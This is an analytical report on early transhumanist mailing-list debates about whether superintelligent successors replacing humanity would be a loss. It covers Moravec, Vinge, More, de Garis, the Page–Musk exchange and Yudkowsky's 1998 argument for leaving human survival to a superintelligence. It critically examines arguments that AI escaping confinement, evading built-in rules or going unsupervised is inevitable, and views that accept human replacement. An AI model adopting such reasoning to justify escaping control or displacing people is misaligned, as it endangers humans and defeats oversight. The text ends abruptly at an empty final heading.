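# The early transhumanist debate on whether human dominance matters more than the quality of the future

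## The mailing lists and the question they argued about

Transhumanism is a family of philosophies that favor using science and technology to move beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. In the 1990s and early 2000s, much of the movement's discussion took place on two email lists, Extropians and SL4. Many members of both lists expected machines far more intelligent than any person, and they disagreed about what the world would lose if such machines displaced humanity. Some thought humans should stay in charge, or at least survive. Others thought this wish was parochial and should give way to whatever future is best for minds of every kind.

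### Extropians and SL4

The older list grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine whose title is a made-up opposite of "entropy". Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to California, and his friend T. O. Morrow published the first issue in August or September 1988, in 50 copies. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew some of the members, dates the email list to 1991 and the first conference to 1994.

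According to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), the list drew thousands of subscribers, most of whom never met another Extropian in person. Hughes, a sociologist who wanted a more democratic transhumanism, disliked the list's tone, but he also reported a poll of its members from early 2002. More than 80% were male, more than half were under 30, and 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Asked when the next breakthrough would "radically reshape the future of humanity", they gave an average date of 2017, when more than half of them would still be under 45.

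Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) names Hal Finney, Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Sasha Chislenko, and Anders Sandberg, later a neuroscience student in Sweden, among the thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, belonged to the same circle, so he is not a neutral witness. He conceded that the quality of the posts varied ("putting it mildly") but thought the best were well ahead of anything in print. Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, was among the youngest of the prominent posters and matters most for what follows.

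The movement's official statements didn't settle whether humans had to be part of the future. More defined transhumanism as seeking the "evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form". The Transhumanist Declaration, which Bostrom, Sandberg and several dozen others began drafting in 1998, said it would be tragic if "intelligent life went extinct" and advocated "the well-being of all sentience", including artificial minds. Someone who wanted humans to rule forever could sign it, as could someone who looked forward to humans being painlessly replaced.

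Most of what members wrote in the list's first years is lost. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom, a long-standing member, told Yudkowsky that the list had once admitted only paying members, who could not pass postings on to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared this to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. He had thought the list began in 1996, apparently because the archive did. The surviving evidence therefore starts in the mid-1990s. It includes a December 1998 exchange in which Yudkowsky argued for leaving human survival to a superintelligence, but we cannot tell from it who first made most of the arguments.

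At least one side of the debate is older than the archive. The roboticist Hans Moravec's keynote at the 1994 conference was about how robots would inevitably supersede humans. According to Goertzel, Moravec had told the writer Mark Dery a year earlier that "what really matters in the long run is what's left over".

In April 1999 Yudkowsky set up a small, restricted mailing list for people trying to bring about superhuman intelligence as fast as possible. The charter, which Yudkowsky (1999) posted in *LIST: Singularitarians*, excluded philosophy, ethics and the question "Whether a future is desirable in principle". Anyone who wanted to discuss these topics was to use the Extropians list.

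SL4 came the next year. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first message to 6 February 2000, on the strength of the list's own archive. A history page on LessWrong, a later discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, puts the list's creation "around 2001", but that is too late, since a message to SL4 from 12 March 2000 survives. (The day before SL4's first message, Assange (2000), the future founder of WikiLeaks, had asked on Extropians whether a moderated version of that list existed. Nothing connects the two events except the date.)

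SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", from a scale Yudkowsky had devised for ideas about future technology. A person's level measures which ideas no longer shock them. Yudkowsky explained in *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that someone at level two should be able to think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair". Level four was for the strangest ideas. *My recollection of how this all got started*, a participant's memoir, describes SL4 as a breakaway from Extropians for discussing those ideas coherently, with human-level and stronger AI as the big topic. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list.

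The lists shared members, and SL4's chat page noted "considerable overlap" between the people in its chat room and those in the Extropians'. But in July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute, whose stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. A question about the ideal future could now affect what somebody tried to program.

### Superintelligence, the Singularity, posthumans and uploads

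A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than us at all intellectual work could design a better machine than we could, because designing machines is intellectual work. That machine could then design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

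The Singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human minds emerge and the future is no longer under ordinary human direction. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the word this sense. In *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) named four routes to it: computers that "wake up", networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

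Vinge also argued that nobody could keep control afterwards. Good had made his prediction on the condition that the machine was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool "than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". He argued that it would escape confinement, just as a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly would find a way out after some years of thinking. Built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and human competition would favour the rival. Competition would defeat a ban as well.

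If these arguments are right, lasting human control was never possible, and the dispute can only be about what else of humanity might survive. But the arguments are brief. The prison story assumes a mind that wants to escape, and Vinge offers no evidence that effective rules must reduce a mind's ability so much. He did allow that people would have some influence at the start, comparing them to someone who sets off an avalanche and may be able to choose the first nudge.

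He thought that humanity might die out or, worse, that human-level minds might survive as components of larger minds, with some doing nothing but signal processing. The best he could ask for was that humans would "become their own successors" and that those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps by being given the illusion of being masters.

A posthuman is a being whose capacities far exceed those of present humans, whether it is a person who has changed enormously or a machine with no human past. Vinge thought that a human mind that stayed at the same capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. To live indefinitely it would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling even a mind that began as human could then have with its original self.

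Uploading is the transfer of a human mind from a brain to a computer so that the person continues there. Bostrom describes three steps. First, someone scans a brain in enough detail, perhaps by putting thin slices of it under powerful microscopes. Next, they use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons and combine it with computer models of each type of neuron. Finally, they run the combined model on a powerful computer. If it works, the mind exists as software, with its memories and personality intact, and can live in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person would survive or merely leave behind a very good copy.

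Participants also disagreed about how much anyone could know about posthumans. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks that September discussing Vinge's idea of the singularity on the Extropians list, with Vinge taking part. Hanson pressed for a definite claim about how fast change would come. Vinge answered that his point was just that superhuman intelligence looked achievable and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than past progress. Hanson gave up, complaining that "singularity" seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

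Finney's contribution bears more directly on the value of such a future. He was replying to the common claim that posthumans would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond an insect's. Finney pointed out that insects cope fairly well with the human behaviour that affects them. A butterfly has no idea what a person is, but it avoids large animals, which is usually enough to keep it safe. Humans might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans without following their thoughts. If he was wrong, nobody could compare a posthuman future with a human one, and there would be little to argue about. Even if he was right, we might not be able to tell whether posthumans' lives were going well, since judging that takes much more insight than avoiding danger.

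### Four meanings of "humanity continuing"

The hope that humanity will continue can be a hope for at least four different things:

- Control: humans keep decisive power over the future. The name for this below is human primacy.
- Personal survival: the people now alive go on living.
- Descent: beings descended from humans exist, whether by birth or by uploading and enhancement.
- Values: what humans care about persists, in whatever minds come to care about it.

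One of these outcomes can easily occur without the others. People could survive for a million years, well cared for, while a machine made every important decision. Humans could hold power for a thousand generations even if everyone now alive died at the usual age. A machine with no human ancestor might share most of our values even if our descendants shared none of them.

This report draws the division; people on the lists slid from one meaning to another, sometimes within a sentence. The SL4 message of March 2000 passed on a *Washington Post* report that Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, feared "something like extinction" from new technologies, which is a worry about survival. Greg A (2000), who ran a software company, replied on the list with a plan to extend "humanity's control of the universe" through automation, while restraining its growth so as not to dilute "our essential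 humanity". He began with control and ended with something closer to values, and he seems to have assumed that securing both would answer a fear about survival. It might not, because a plan could succeed at any one of the three and fail at the others.

### Four test futures

Four possible futures help test the arguments. In future A, humans stay in control of a modest, static world. Vinge described a similar world, in which hardware stops improving and the Singularity never comes. It might be a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. In future B, everyone uploads and grows into a posthuman, and no biological humans remain. This resembles Vinge's hope that humans would be their own successors, except that in his version some people stay behind. In future C, conscious, flourishing machines with alien values replace us. In future D, the machines that replace us accomplish vast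 things, perhaps including science and engineering on a scale we can't imagine, but they have no conscious experience.

| Future | Humans in control | People now alive survive | Descendants of humans exist | Human values persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: modest human world | Yes | Yes, for ordinary lifetimes | Yes | Yes |
| B: universal uploading | Only if posthumans count as human | Only if an upload is the same person | Yes, in altered form | Uncertain |
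| C: flourishing alien machines | No | No | No | No |
| D: machines without experience | No | No | No | At most as goals the machines pursue |

Future B is hard to classify because two of its entries depend on what counts as a human and what counts as the same person. Someone may object to B because human bodies are lost, or because they doubt that anyone survives the upload. C and D are alike in control, survival and descent, and differ mainly in whether anyone is there to have a life. That difference is not about humanity, so a person who cares only that humans continue has little reason to prefer either. For a person who cares about minds in general, the choice between them may matter more than anything else in the table.

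The defender of humanity claims that human beings are entitled to want their own kind to survive and keep the final say over the future, and need not give up either for the sake of other minds, no matter how much wiser, happier or more accomplished those minds would be. The opponent claims that a future is good because of the lives and achievements in it, whichever minds they belong to. If successors could do better than we can, the opponent argues, clinging to human rule or even human existence at their expense would be mere prejudice in favour of our own kind.

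## The argument that being replaced by better successors is no loss

In September 2000 Barbara Lamar told the Extropians list that she saw no reason for the human species to continue in anything like its present form once superintelligence arrived, and asked whether this was sad. Christian Weisgerber, a non-member whose reply reached the list on 6 September, suggested looking at the question from the past. He asked how sad it was that some life-form had disappeared as it evolved into something different, and eventually into us. He thought it "pretty hypocritical to mourn the passing of Homo sapiens" if you don't mourn *Homo erectus* or any other ancestor back to the first cell.

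The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humanity is one stage in a longer development of life and intelligence.
2. Nobody mourns the earlier stages.
3. The next stage will be better than ours.
4. So it is inconsistent to mourn our own passing, and our replacement is no loss.

Weisgerber supplied the first two premises. He didn't claim that the next stage would be better, and a charge of hypocrisy doesn't require that claim, only that people react differently to two similar cases. But someone who accepts the charge can answer it by mourning *Homo erectus* too. To show that nothing is lost, and not just that people grieve inconsistently, the argument needs premise 3, which came mainly from Hans Moravec.

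### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that evolution could continue without humans. Humans inherit both genes and a growing stock of culture, which they keep in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still depends on living people to maintain it and pass it on, but it depends on them less as machines do more of this work, and it will no longer need them once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover", after which our DNA "will find itself out of a job". He wrote, without meaning it as a warning, that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

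In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a summary of his later book *Robot*, Moravec granted that robots could quickly displace us from existence. This alarmed him less than it alarmed many others, because he thought of the machines as our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He hoped we would have a comfortable retirement first, with "tame" superintelligences looking after us for a while, as some grown children look after elderly parents.

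In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, Platt suggested to Moravec that the machines would bring about our demise. Moravec replied that he didn't consider it a demise, and that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, complained that Moravec's *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

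Moravec thought the next stage would be better partly because we would sooner or later face something we couldn't survive in our present form, such as a comet, a disease or an unstable sun. He also appealed to boredom, asking Platt whether we really wanted more of "the same old human soap opera". His third reason was that the universe has room for far more thinking than we do in it. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, which *Extropy* published the following March, Moravec (1992) estimated that a human mind with a simulated body and surroundings would take about 10¹⁸ bits of storage, and a city of a million such people about 10²⁴. The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, they would hold 10³⁰ cities, far more than the number of stars in the visible universe.

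Moravec didn't expect humans to fill them. In a computer world where minds pay for memory and processing time out of what they earn, an uploaded human would resemble someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. Because simulating a body is expensive, the upload would have good economic reasons to drop it, then buy better thinking routines from the AIs, and keep swapping parts until the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". So whether people joined the machines or stayed behind, they would leave the future to something else. Moravec offered the consolation that these minds would sometimes recall the human past in such detail that the people in it would live again.

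### Humanity as a transitional stage

Premise 1 had official backing. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, called humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, gave humans a job to go with the position: "Our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors." He thought every other technology-using species had the same role. (By early 2002 Yudkowsky was calling the document "a bit obsolete", though he still recommended it to a list member as a place to start.)

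Much of the dispute is about whether people would become their successors or create them, because someone who becomes a successor may still exist afterwards, while someone who creates one may not. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, treated the difference as a matter of description. Once machines could reason like humans, humanity would have "produced a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, "depending on your point of view". For a person who dies in the process, it is hard to accept that the difference is just a matter of description.

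More leaned heavily towards humans becoming their successors rather than being replaced by them. He wanted "values centered on our well being", made self-transformation one of his seven principles, and expected people to integrate intelligent technology into themselves. He also wanted social experiments to have the consent of everyone involved. Calling humanity a stage didn't commit him to replacing it with something else, just as calling adolescence a stage doesn't imply that somebody else should replace the adolescent.

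The claim that evolution moves in stages is also doubtful. The writer Kevin Kelly points out on The Technium that new species mostly fit in among the old ones, and that most extinctions have causes such as comets or climate change, not displacement by other species. If he is right, the history of life gives us little reason to think that successors must take our place. But I wouldn't rely on this, because humans are also a new kind of species, and they have wiped out plenty of others without meaning to.

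### Whether machines would be like children

Kelly nevertheless likes Moravec's idea that robots are our children. Parents usually accept that their children will outlive them, surpass them and run the world after them, partly because the children will resemble them. Moravec claimed that machines would resemble us too. AbeBooks quotes a passage from *Robot* describing machines that will "share our goals and values".

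But Moravec also thought that the future belonged to "wild" intelligences beyond our constraints, not to the machines we had brought up carefully, and in *The Age of Robots* he described how they would go wild. Robot-run companies keep research divisions in space. Human voters control the companies through taxes and through laws built into their software. When a parent company fails, its division no longer has customers or taxes, rarely meets a situation where the laws apply, and goes on redesigning itself without supervision.

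Moravec answered that minds that live for ages and remember everyone they deal with will do better if they behave decently, because others can then trust them. This works when both sides have something to trade. Humans might not, and Moravec described a possible fate for them that few parents expect from their children. He wrote that an entity that failed to keep up was "likely to be eaten", and that this "may be routine for humans who dally too long".

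The comparison is also wrong about the cause of death. People die whether or not they have children, but if machines take the matter and energy that people need, the machines will have caused those deaths. Some parents would give up their own lives for their children, but few people think they may give up their neighbours' lives too.

When Platt asked about people who didn't want this kind of progress, Moravec said they would get used to it and nobody would force it on them. They would choose to buy a housecleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious. But buying a housecleaning robot doesn't mean agreeing to the end of the human race, and nobody gets to vote on what an orphaned research division does in the asteroid belt.

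### Whether later means better

Evolution favours whatever survives and reproduces, whether or not it is good in any other way, as Moravec knew. He wrote that even among minds that redesign themselves, "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter", and that later generations would descend from "the lucky few who happen to make mostly correct choices". A choice is correct in this sense if the mind that makes it survives. Wisdom might help a mind survive, but so might quickly taking other minds' resources, and Moravec expected parasites to thrive as well. Bostrom later argued that continued evolution could destroy most of what we value.

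People who find premise 3 obvious may be thinking of a selective example, the line of descent from bacteria to us. We picked out that line because it led to us, and we are also the ones ranking the outcomes. Other lines led to tapeworms and to cave fish that have lost their eyes.

More had a measure of progress that didn't depend on survival. He defined extropy as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". Machines with no conscious experience, as in future D, could score well on most of this. He could still reject such a future because he also cared about well-being. In that case, well-being is what makes one future better than another, and we'd have to find out whether a particular successor has any, since we can't infer that from its place in the sequence.

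### Deaths that nobody chose

Premise 2 is true or nearly true, but a lack of grief is a poor measure of loss. Hardly anyone grieves for the victims of a tenth-century massacre, but we don't conclude that it did them no harm or that another massacre would be acceptable.

*Homo erectus* also differs from us in that nobody decided it should die out. We accept that people die of old age without accepting that anyone may kill them. In *Mind Children*, Moravec himself borrowed Richard Dawkins's picture of evolution as a blind watchmaker and said that humans, having acquired partial sight, could now guide the watchmaker's hand. If so, some people would be imposing replacement on others, and they would have to justify it.

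By 1995 he sounded less sure that anyone could guide progress. He told Platt that people like him were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and that progress happened to people just as natural evolution did. This would restore the parallel with *Homo erectus*. However, if nobody can guide progress, there is little point in urging humanity to give way to its successors.

A defender of Weisgerber could say that he was discussing whether being replaced is sad, not whether it is permissible to replace people. That's fair, since Lamar had asked about sadness. Read this way, the argument might help someone accept a change that is going to happen anyway, but it gives nobody a reason to bring the change about.

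Another problem with the example is that *Homo erectus*, as Weisgerber described it, disappeared by evolving into something else. Each generation raised the next, and we are the species' descendants. This resembles future B, where everyone uploads and grows into a posthuman, but not C or D, where machines replace us and we have no descendants. Weisgerber may have partly recognized this, because he ended by remarking that how one feels about being among the last humans depends on what one considers human.

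### Becoming something better

A year earlier, Max More had distinguished between minds that are more capable than ours and minds that are hostile to us. In July 1999 a list member called den Otter argued that a superintelligence would have no more reason to help us than we have to help ants, and every reason to prevent competition. He therefore wanted people to upload themselves before experimenting with strong AI. On 28 July More rejected most of this reasoning. He wrote that by the same logic we should keep children ignorant so that they can't compete with us, and argued that more capable people mean more ideas and goods for everyone. But he agreed that some superintelligences might want to wipe us out, and that it made sense to meet them from a position of strength.

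Max More preferred enhancing human intelligence to building independent superintelligences. Unlike Moravec and (if More had read him correctly) Yudkowsky, he had no interest in being "superceded by something better" and wanted to "*become* something better" himself.

This reply is compatible with premises 1 and 3. Even if More agreed that humanity is a stage and that the next stage will be better, he could still reject the conclusion, because his wish is about who gets to be in the future, which those premises don't address. Den Otter was blunter in a message that Yudkowsky quoted on 1 August, saying that he couldn't care less about offspring, artificial or biological, and wanted "to experience the future myself".

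Yudkowsky answered that the first superintelligences should decide whether AIs replaced or uploaded us. He would oppose Moravec if Moravec tried to program human extinction into them, and would equally oppose anyone who demanded human survival at all costs. He also had a practical objection. If he did nothing, he expected a war fought with nanotechnology to come first, then AI, then uploading. He was trying to speed up AI because it was the first desirable item in the sequence, and uploading was "just too far down". By then, More had admitted that he didn't know how much anyone could influence the order.

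Even if enhancement comes first, More's argument requires that the person who starts the process survive it. He wouldn't mind Moravec's prediction that an upload who keeps swapping parts will stop being human, since he had no wish to stay human. He might mind if the result no longer remembered him or cared about anything he had cared about. Becoming something better would then be hard to distinguish from being slowly replaced.

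### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains, predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989) that twenty-first-century politics would revolve around who or what was to be the dominant species. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, told the Extropians list about a *Wired* interview in which de Garis named the two sides of this dispute. Cosmists want to build "artilects", or artificial intellects, with superhuman minds, and Terrans want to stop them. Finney compared him to Moravec, who also expected superintelligence to develop in space. But Moravec thought the AIs would leave Earth alone for some time, whereas de Garis expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists and try to destroy them.

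De Garis's 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War* sets out each side's case. For Cosmists, the evolutionary argument is almost a religion, with humanity as "the stepping stone to the creation of a higher form of being". Terrans reply that artilects might regard us as pests and exterminate us, and that Cosmists are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. This is a good objection, but de Garis's Terrans are also prepared to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of humans, and to do so before the artilects grow too strong.

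The paper's third camp, the Cyborgs, want to turn themselves into artilects by adding components to their own brains. This camp would have suited More. Some Cyborgs hope to avoid the conflict by having everyone become an artilect, but the Terrans see little difference between an artilect and a heavily enhanced human, and plan to kill the Cyborgs along with the Cosmists. The distinction between becoming an artilect and being superseded by one may matter enormously to the person who becomes one, but not at all to the people around them.

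De Garis's forecast of billions of deaths extrapolates from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which is little evidence. He also reported that audiences at his talks split between 60/40 and 40/60 when asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe us out. These people had come to hear about artilects, so they may not have been typical. A yes vote also only accepts a risk of extinction, so someone who expected humanity to survive would have voted the same way as someone who didn't care.

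### The charge of speciesism

The best-known recent version of the dispute is a quarrel between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) begins with a press report that Page called Musk a "specieist" at Musk's 2015 birthday celebration for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk gave his own account in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had said that would be fine so long as AI survived.

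Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes Musk as repeating an "oft-told story". The story suited his case, since he offered it as the reason OpenAI exists. Tabios' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the jury rejected the suit in May, but the case was about OpenAI's change of structure, so the verdict is not evidence about what Page said.

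If Page did say it, the charge doesn't follow from Musk's objection. A speciesist gives a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. Someone who gave humans and conscious AIs exactly the same weight could still object to AIs killing every human, just as they could object to humans killing every AI. Some philosophers defend partiality towards one's own species, and Musk may well be a speciesist, but he didn't need to be one to find Page's answer alarming.

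Alexander makes a similar point with an alien fleet that is on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander asks whether we should use a clever trick to stop them if we had one, and bets that even Page would say yes. He explains that the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force. Moravec could answer that the aliens aren't our children, but a son who kills his parents for their house violates the same rights the aliens would.

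The appeal to rights rules out conquest but not gentler replacements. In Alexander's optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer sexbots to real relationships. This could happen without violating anyone's rights. For cases like this, he asks whether the successors would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals, and whether they would care about art, science and philosophy. He doesn't expect AIs to meet these conditions by default. If he is right, people can't rely on evolution to make premise 3 true and would have to work for it themselves.

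He is also sceptical of More's solution. He notes that people have never merged with their tools, although surgeons could implant swords in our arms. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects human-AI combinations to fall behind pure AIs in the same way. This is Moravec's diving suit argument, with some evidence from chess. It is a bigger problem for people who hoped to stay ahead of AI than for More, who wanted to become something better and didn't say that he had to come first.

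Others still look forward to succession. Alexander quotes a website of the effective accelerationists, who want to speed up technological progress: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* takes a gentler view. It discusses Musk's remark that humanity may be a "bootloader" for digital superintelligence, meaning the small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over to it. The essay suggests that Musk may have stumbled on the meaning of life. It argues that a strange future has never stopped people from identifying with the next generation, and that this holds even if the next one turns out to be silicon. But earlier generations were human children, whom people raised and who grew up to be much like them. The two sides disagree about whether that attachment should carry over to silicon.

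In Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*, Musk himself compares AI to a very smart child, telling the court that you can't control it once it grows up but can try to instil honesty, integrity and care for humanity in it. He takes the comparison as a reason to worry about the child's upbringing, which is closer to how parents behave than Moravec's view that having such children is a reason for humans to give way to them.

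## Yudkowsky's 1998 argument for leaving human survival to a superintelligence

In August 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that the first superintelligences should decide what became of humans. He had posted an argument for this conclusion to the Extropians list eight months earlier. The argument starts from the idea that nobody knows what is worth wanting, and ends with a reason to build a mind that can find out. It does not rely on evolution or on the idea that machines are our children.

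Yudkowsky's argument came out of a quarrel with Paul Hughes, a list member (not the sociologist who wrote about the movement). Yudkowsky had said his allegiance was to "the Singularity first, humanity second". If a friendly Singularity was impossible, he added, "at least our deaths will be the ethically correct thing to do". Paul Hughes (1998) quoted these remarks on 2 December and replied that he didn't care at all about a Singularity that ended his existence, and that he would abandon logic if it ever conflicted with his survival.

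Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day, saying he didn't trust the goals evolution had given people, including his own, and wanted a goal that came from reasoning alone. He said he had derived his main goal, the Singularity, by "a tight logic chain of minimal length", and challenged anyone to find a shorter one that didn't assume its own conclusion. Alejandro Dubrovsky, another member, asked to see Yudkowsky's chain.

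Yudkowsky also gave a practical reason for hurrying to the Singularity, which he repeated in 1999. People might otherwise destroy themselves with nanotechnology first. Hughes accepted that if there was no slower route to a friendly Singularity, anyone who wanted to live should embrace a fast one. But Yudkowsky had said that this practical reason might be a rationalization and wasn't the reasoning he used. His own reasoning would still apply if the Singularity were going to kill us.

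### The three steps

Yudkowsky posted his derivation on 3 December. In it, he distinguishes supergoals, which we want for their own sake, from subgoals, which we want because they serve a supergoal.

1. Start with no supergoals at all.
2. Either at least one goal has value (call this P) or none has. If none has, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility adds nothing for or against any action. We can therefore act as if P were true. We now have a supergoal, but we don't know what it is.
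3. A superintelligence is the best means of finding out what the supergoal is, and having found out, it will try to act accordingly. So creating a superintelligence is a subgoal with positive value.

Yudkowsky pointed out that step 2 doesn't prove that anything has value. For step 3 he relied on two claims about the physical world: that a superintelligence is the best way to discover what has value, and that it will then base its choices on what it discovers. He called both very probable but "too complex to be justified here".

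Yudkowsky called the derivation the "Interim logic", a name from his work on AI design. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) expected AIs to act on interim goals until they became intelligent enough to know the real ones. He had adopted the same approach for himself.

The three steps rest on two assumptions. The first, which Yudkowsky called LA1 (for "logical assumption"), is that moral questions have real answers, which are the same for every observer and don't depend on anyone's opinion. By a real answer he meant something like a provable theorem, an experimental law or a physical object, and our ideas about goals would have to resemble it closely enough that it would be perverse not to call them imperfect approximations of it. The second, RA1 (for "rational assumption"), is that nobody yet knows the answers. He wrote, "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you."

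Yudkowsky defended LA1 in much the same way as step 2. If LA1 was false, he could do whatever he wanted without being wrong, and he wanted to behave as if it was true. He also said that LA1 and RA1, which he jointly called Externalism, weren't part of the derivation and were merely what people had to assume to debate morality rationally. This is hard to accept, because if we already know some of the answers, we have no reason to start from a blank slate in step 1, and if there are no answers, a superintelligence can't discover them in step 3.

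Yudkowsky was inconsistent about how much he was assuming. On 11 January 1999 he wrote that the first rule of Externalism is that morality is an objective reality external to ourselves. James Ganong asked how he knew that it existed, and the next day Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know. He assumed only that "some unknown distinction exists" between better and worse choices, because otherwise he had no way to choose intelligently. This assumption is much closer to step 2 and easier to defend.

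### Why the probability drops out of step 2

Yudkowsky left the probability of P unknown, and simple arithmetic shows why he could. Let *p* be the probability that at least one goal has value, and compare two actions, A and B:

expected value of A − expected value of B = *p* × (expected value of A given P − expected value of B given P) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The last term is zero because A and B are equally worthless if nothing has value. A smaller *p* shrinks the difference between the actions but can't change its sign, so as long as *p* is above zero, whichever action is better given P is better overall.

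Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that achieving the unknown goal is worth 100 and failing is worth 0. If we build a superintelligence, it has a 60% chance of finding and achieving the goal. If we don't, humans have a 10% chance of achieving it by themselves. Given P, building is worth 60 and not building is worth 10.

| Probability that anything has value | Build | Don't build | Difference |
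|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 | 9 | 45 |
| 10% | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In Yudkowsky's argument, building a superintelligence is the better choice in every case considered, so he could be relaxed about the possibility that life is meaningless. In *Singularity Analysis*, he gave a "moderate probability" to a superintelligence concluding that all goals have zero value and ceasing to act, but said he didn't worry about this while the probability was below 100%.

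However, the last term is zero only if "value" covers everything that could matter to the person choosing. Paul Hughes might believe that there is no objective morality and still want very much to stay alive. He would then die in the branch where nothing has objective value, and he wouldn't count his death as zero. Yudkowsky could reply that such wants have no real value, but he had defended LA1 by appealing to what he wanted in case morality wasn't objective. If his wants can settle what he should do in that case, the same must be true for Hughes. For Hughes, the probability would no longer drop out, and he would also need a way to weigh a moral truth against a personal wish.

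### How much depends on step 3

Step 2 doesn't favour any action. For every possible goal that would make A better than B, there is another that would make B better than A, so someone who knows nothing about the goal can't choose between them. Step 3 avoids this problem because finding out what the goal is would help with almost any goal. If you woke up in a strange city knowing only that you had come on an important errand, you would sensibly begin by finding out what the errand was. It is less obvious that humans should entrust their survival to a superintelligence because it seems intelligent enough to work out the goal.

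The result in the example depends entirely on the 60% and the 10%, which come from step 3. If a superintelligence had only a 5% chance of finding and achieving the goal, building would be worth 5 given P, compared with 10 for not building, and would be the worse choice at every value of *p*.

The example also assumed that a superintelligence that fails does no harm. Suppose instead that one with the wrong goal does as much damage as a successful one does good, so that failure is worth −100. Building now is then better than not building only if the chance of success is above 55%, up from 10%. Even if a superintelligence is the most likely way of finding the answer, the case for building one also depends on what happens if it doesn't find the answer, or finds it and does something else. Whether a superintelligence would act rightly is a separate question, and Yudkowsky later changed his mind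 about it.

The derivation does not include human survival as a goal. Step 1 removes it along with every other goal that people start with, step 2 reintroduces a goal without specifying it, and step 3 adds only the superintelligence. Human survival can become a goal again only if the superintelligence discovers that survival has value or serves something that does.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky wrote that our fate would depend on whether superintelligences needed atoms for anything, whether they considered humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed atoms and didn't value us, "we're dead". If they valued us, we might remain human or become superintelligent ourselves, although perhaps only the valuable part of us would survive. If they neither needed our atoms nor valued us, they would probably give us all the computing capacity we wanted or leave us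 alone.

Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and said the arguments changed every month. He had once said that superintelligences would be ethical, but later realized that he had no idea what "ethical" meant and that the ultimate good might involve "rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". He decided he didn't need to know, because the derivation leads to the same course of action whatever the answers are.

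### The odds he gave

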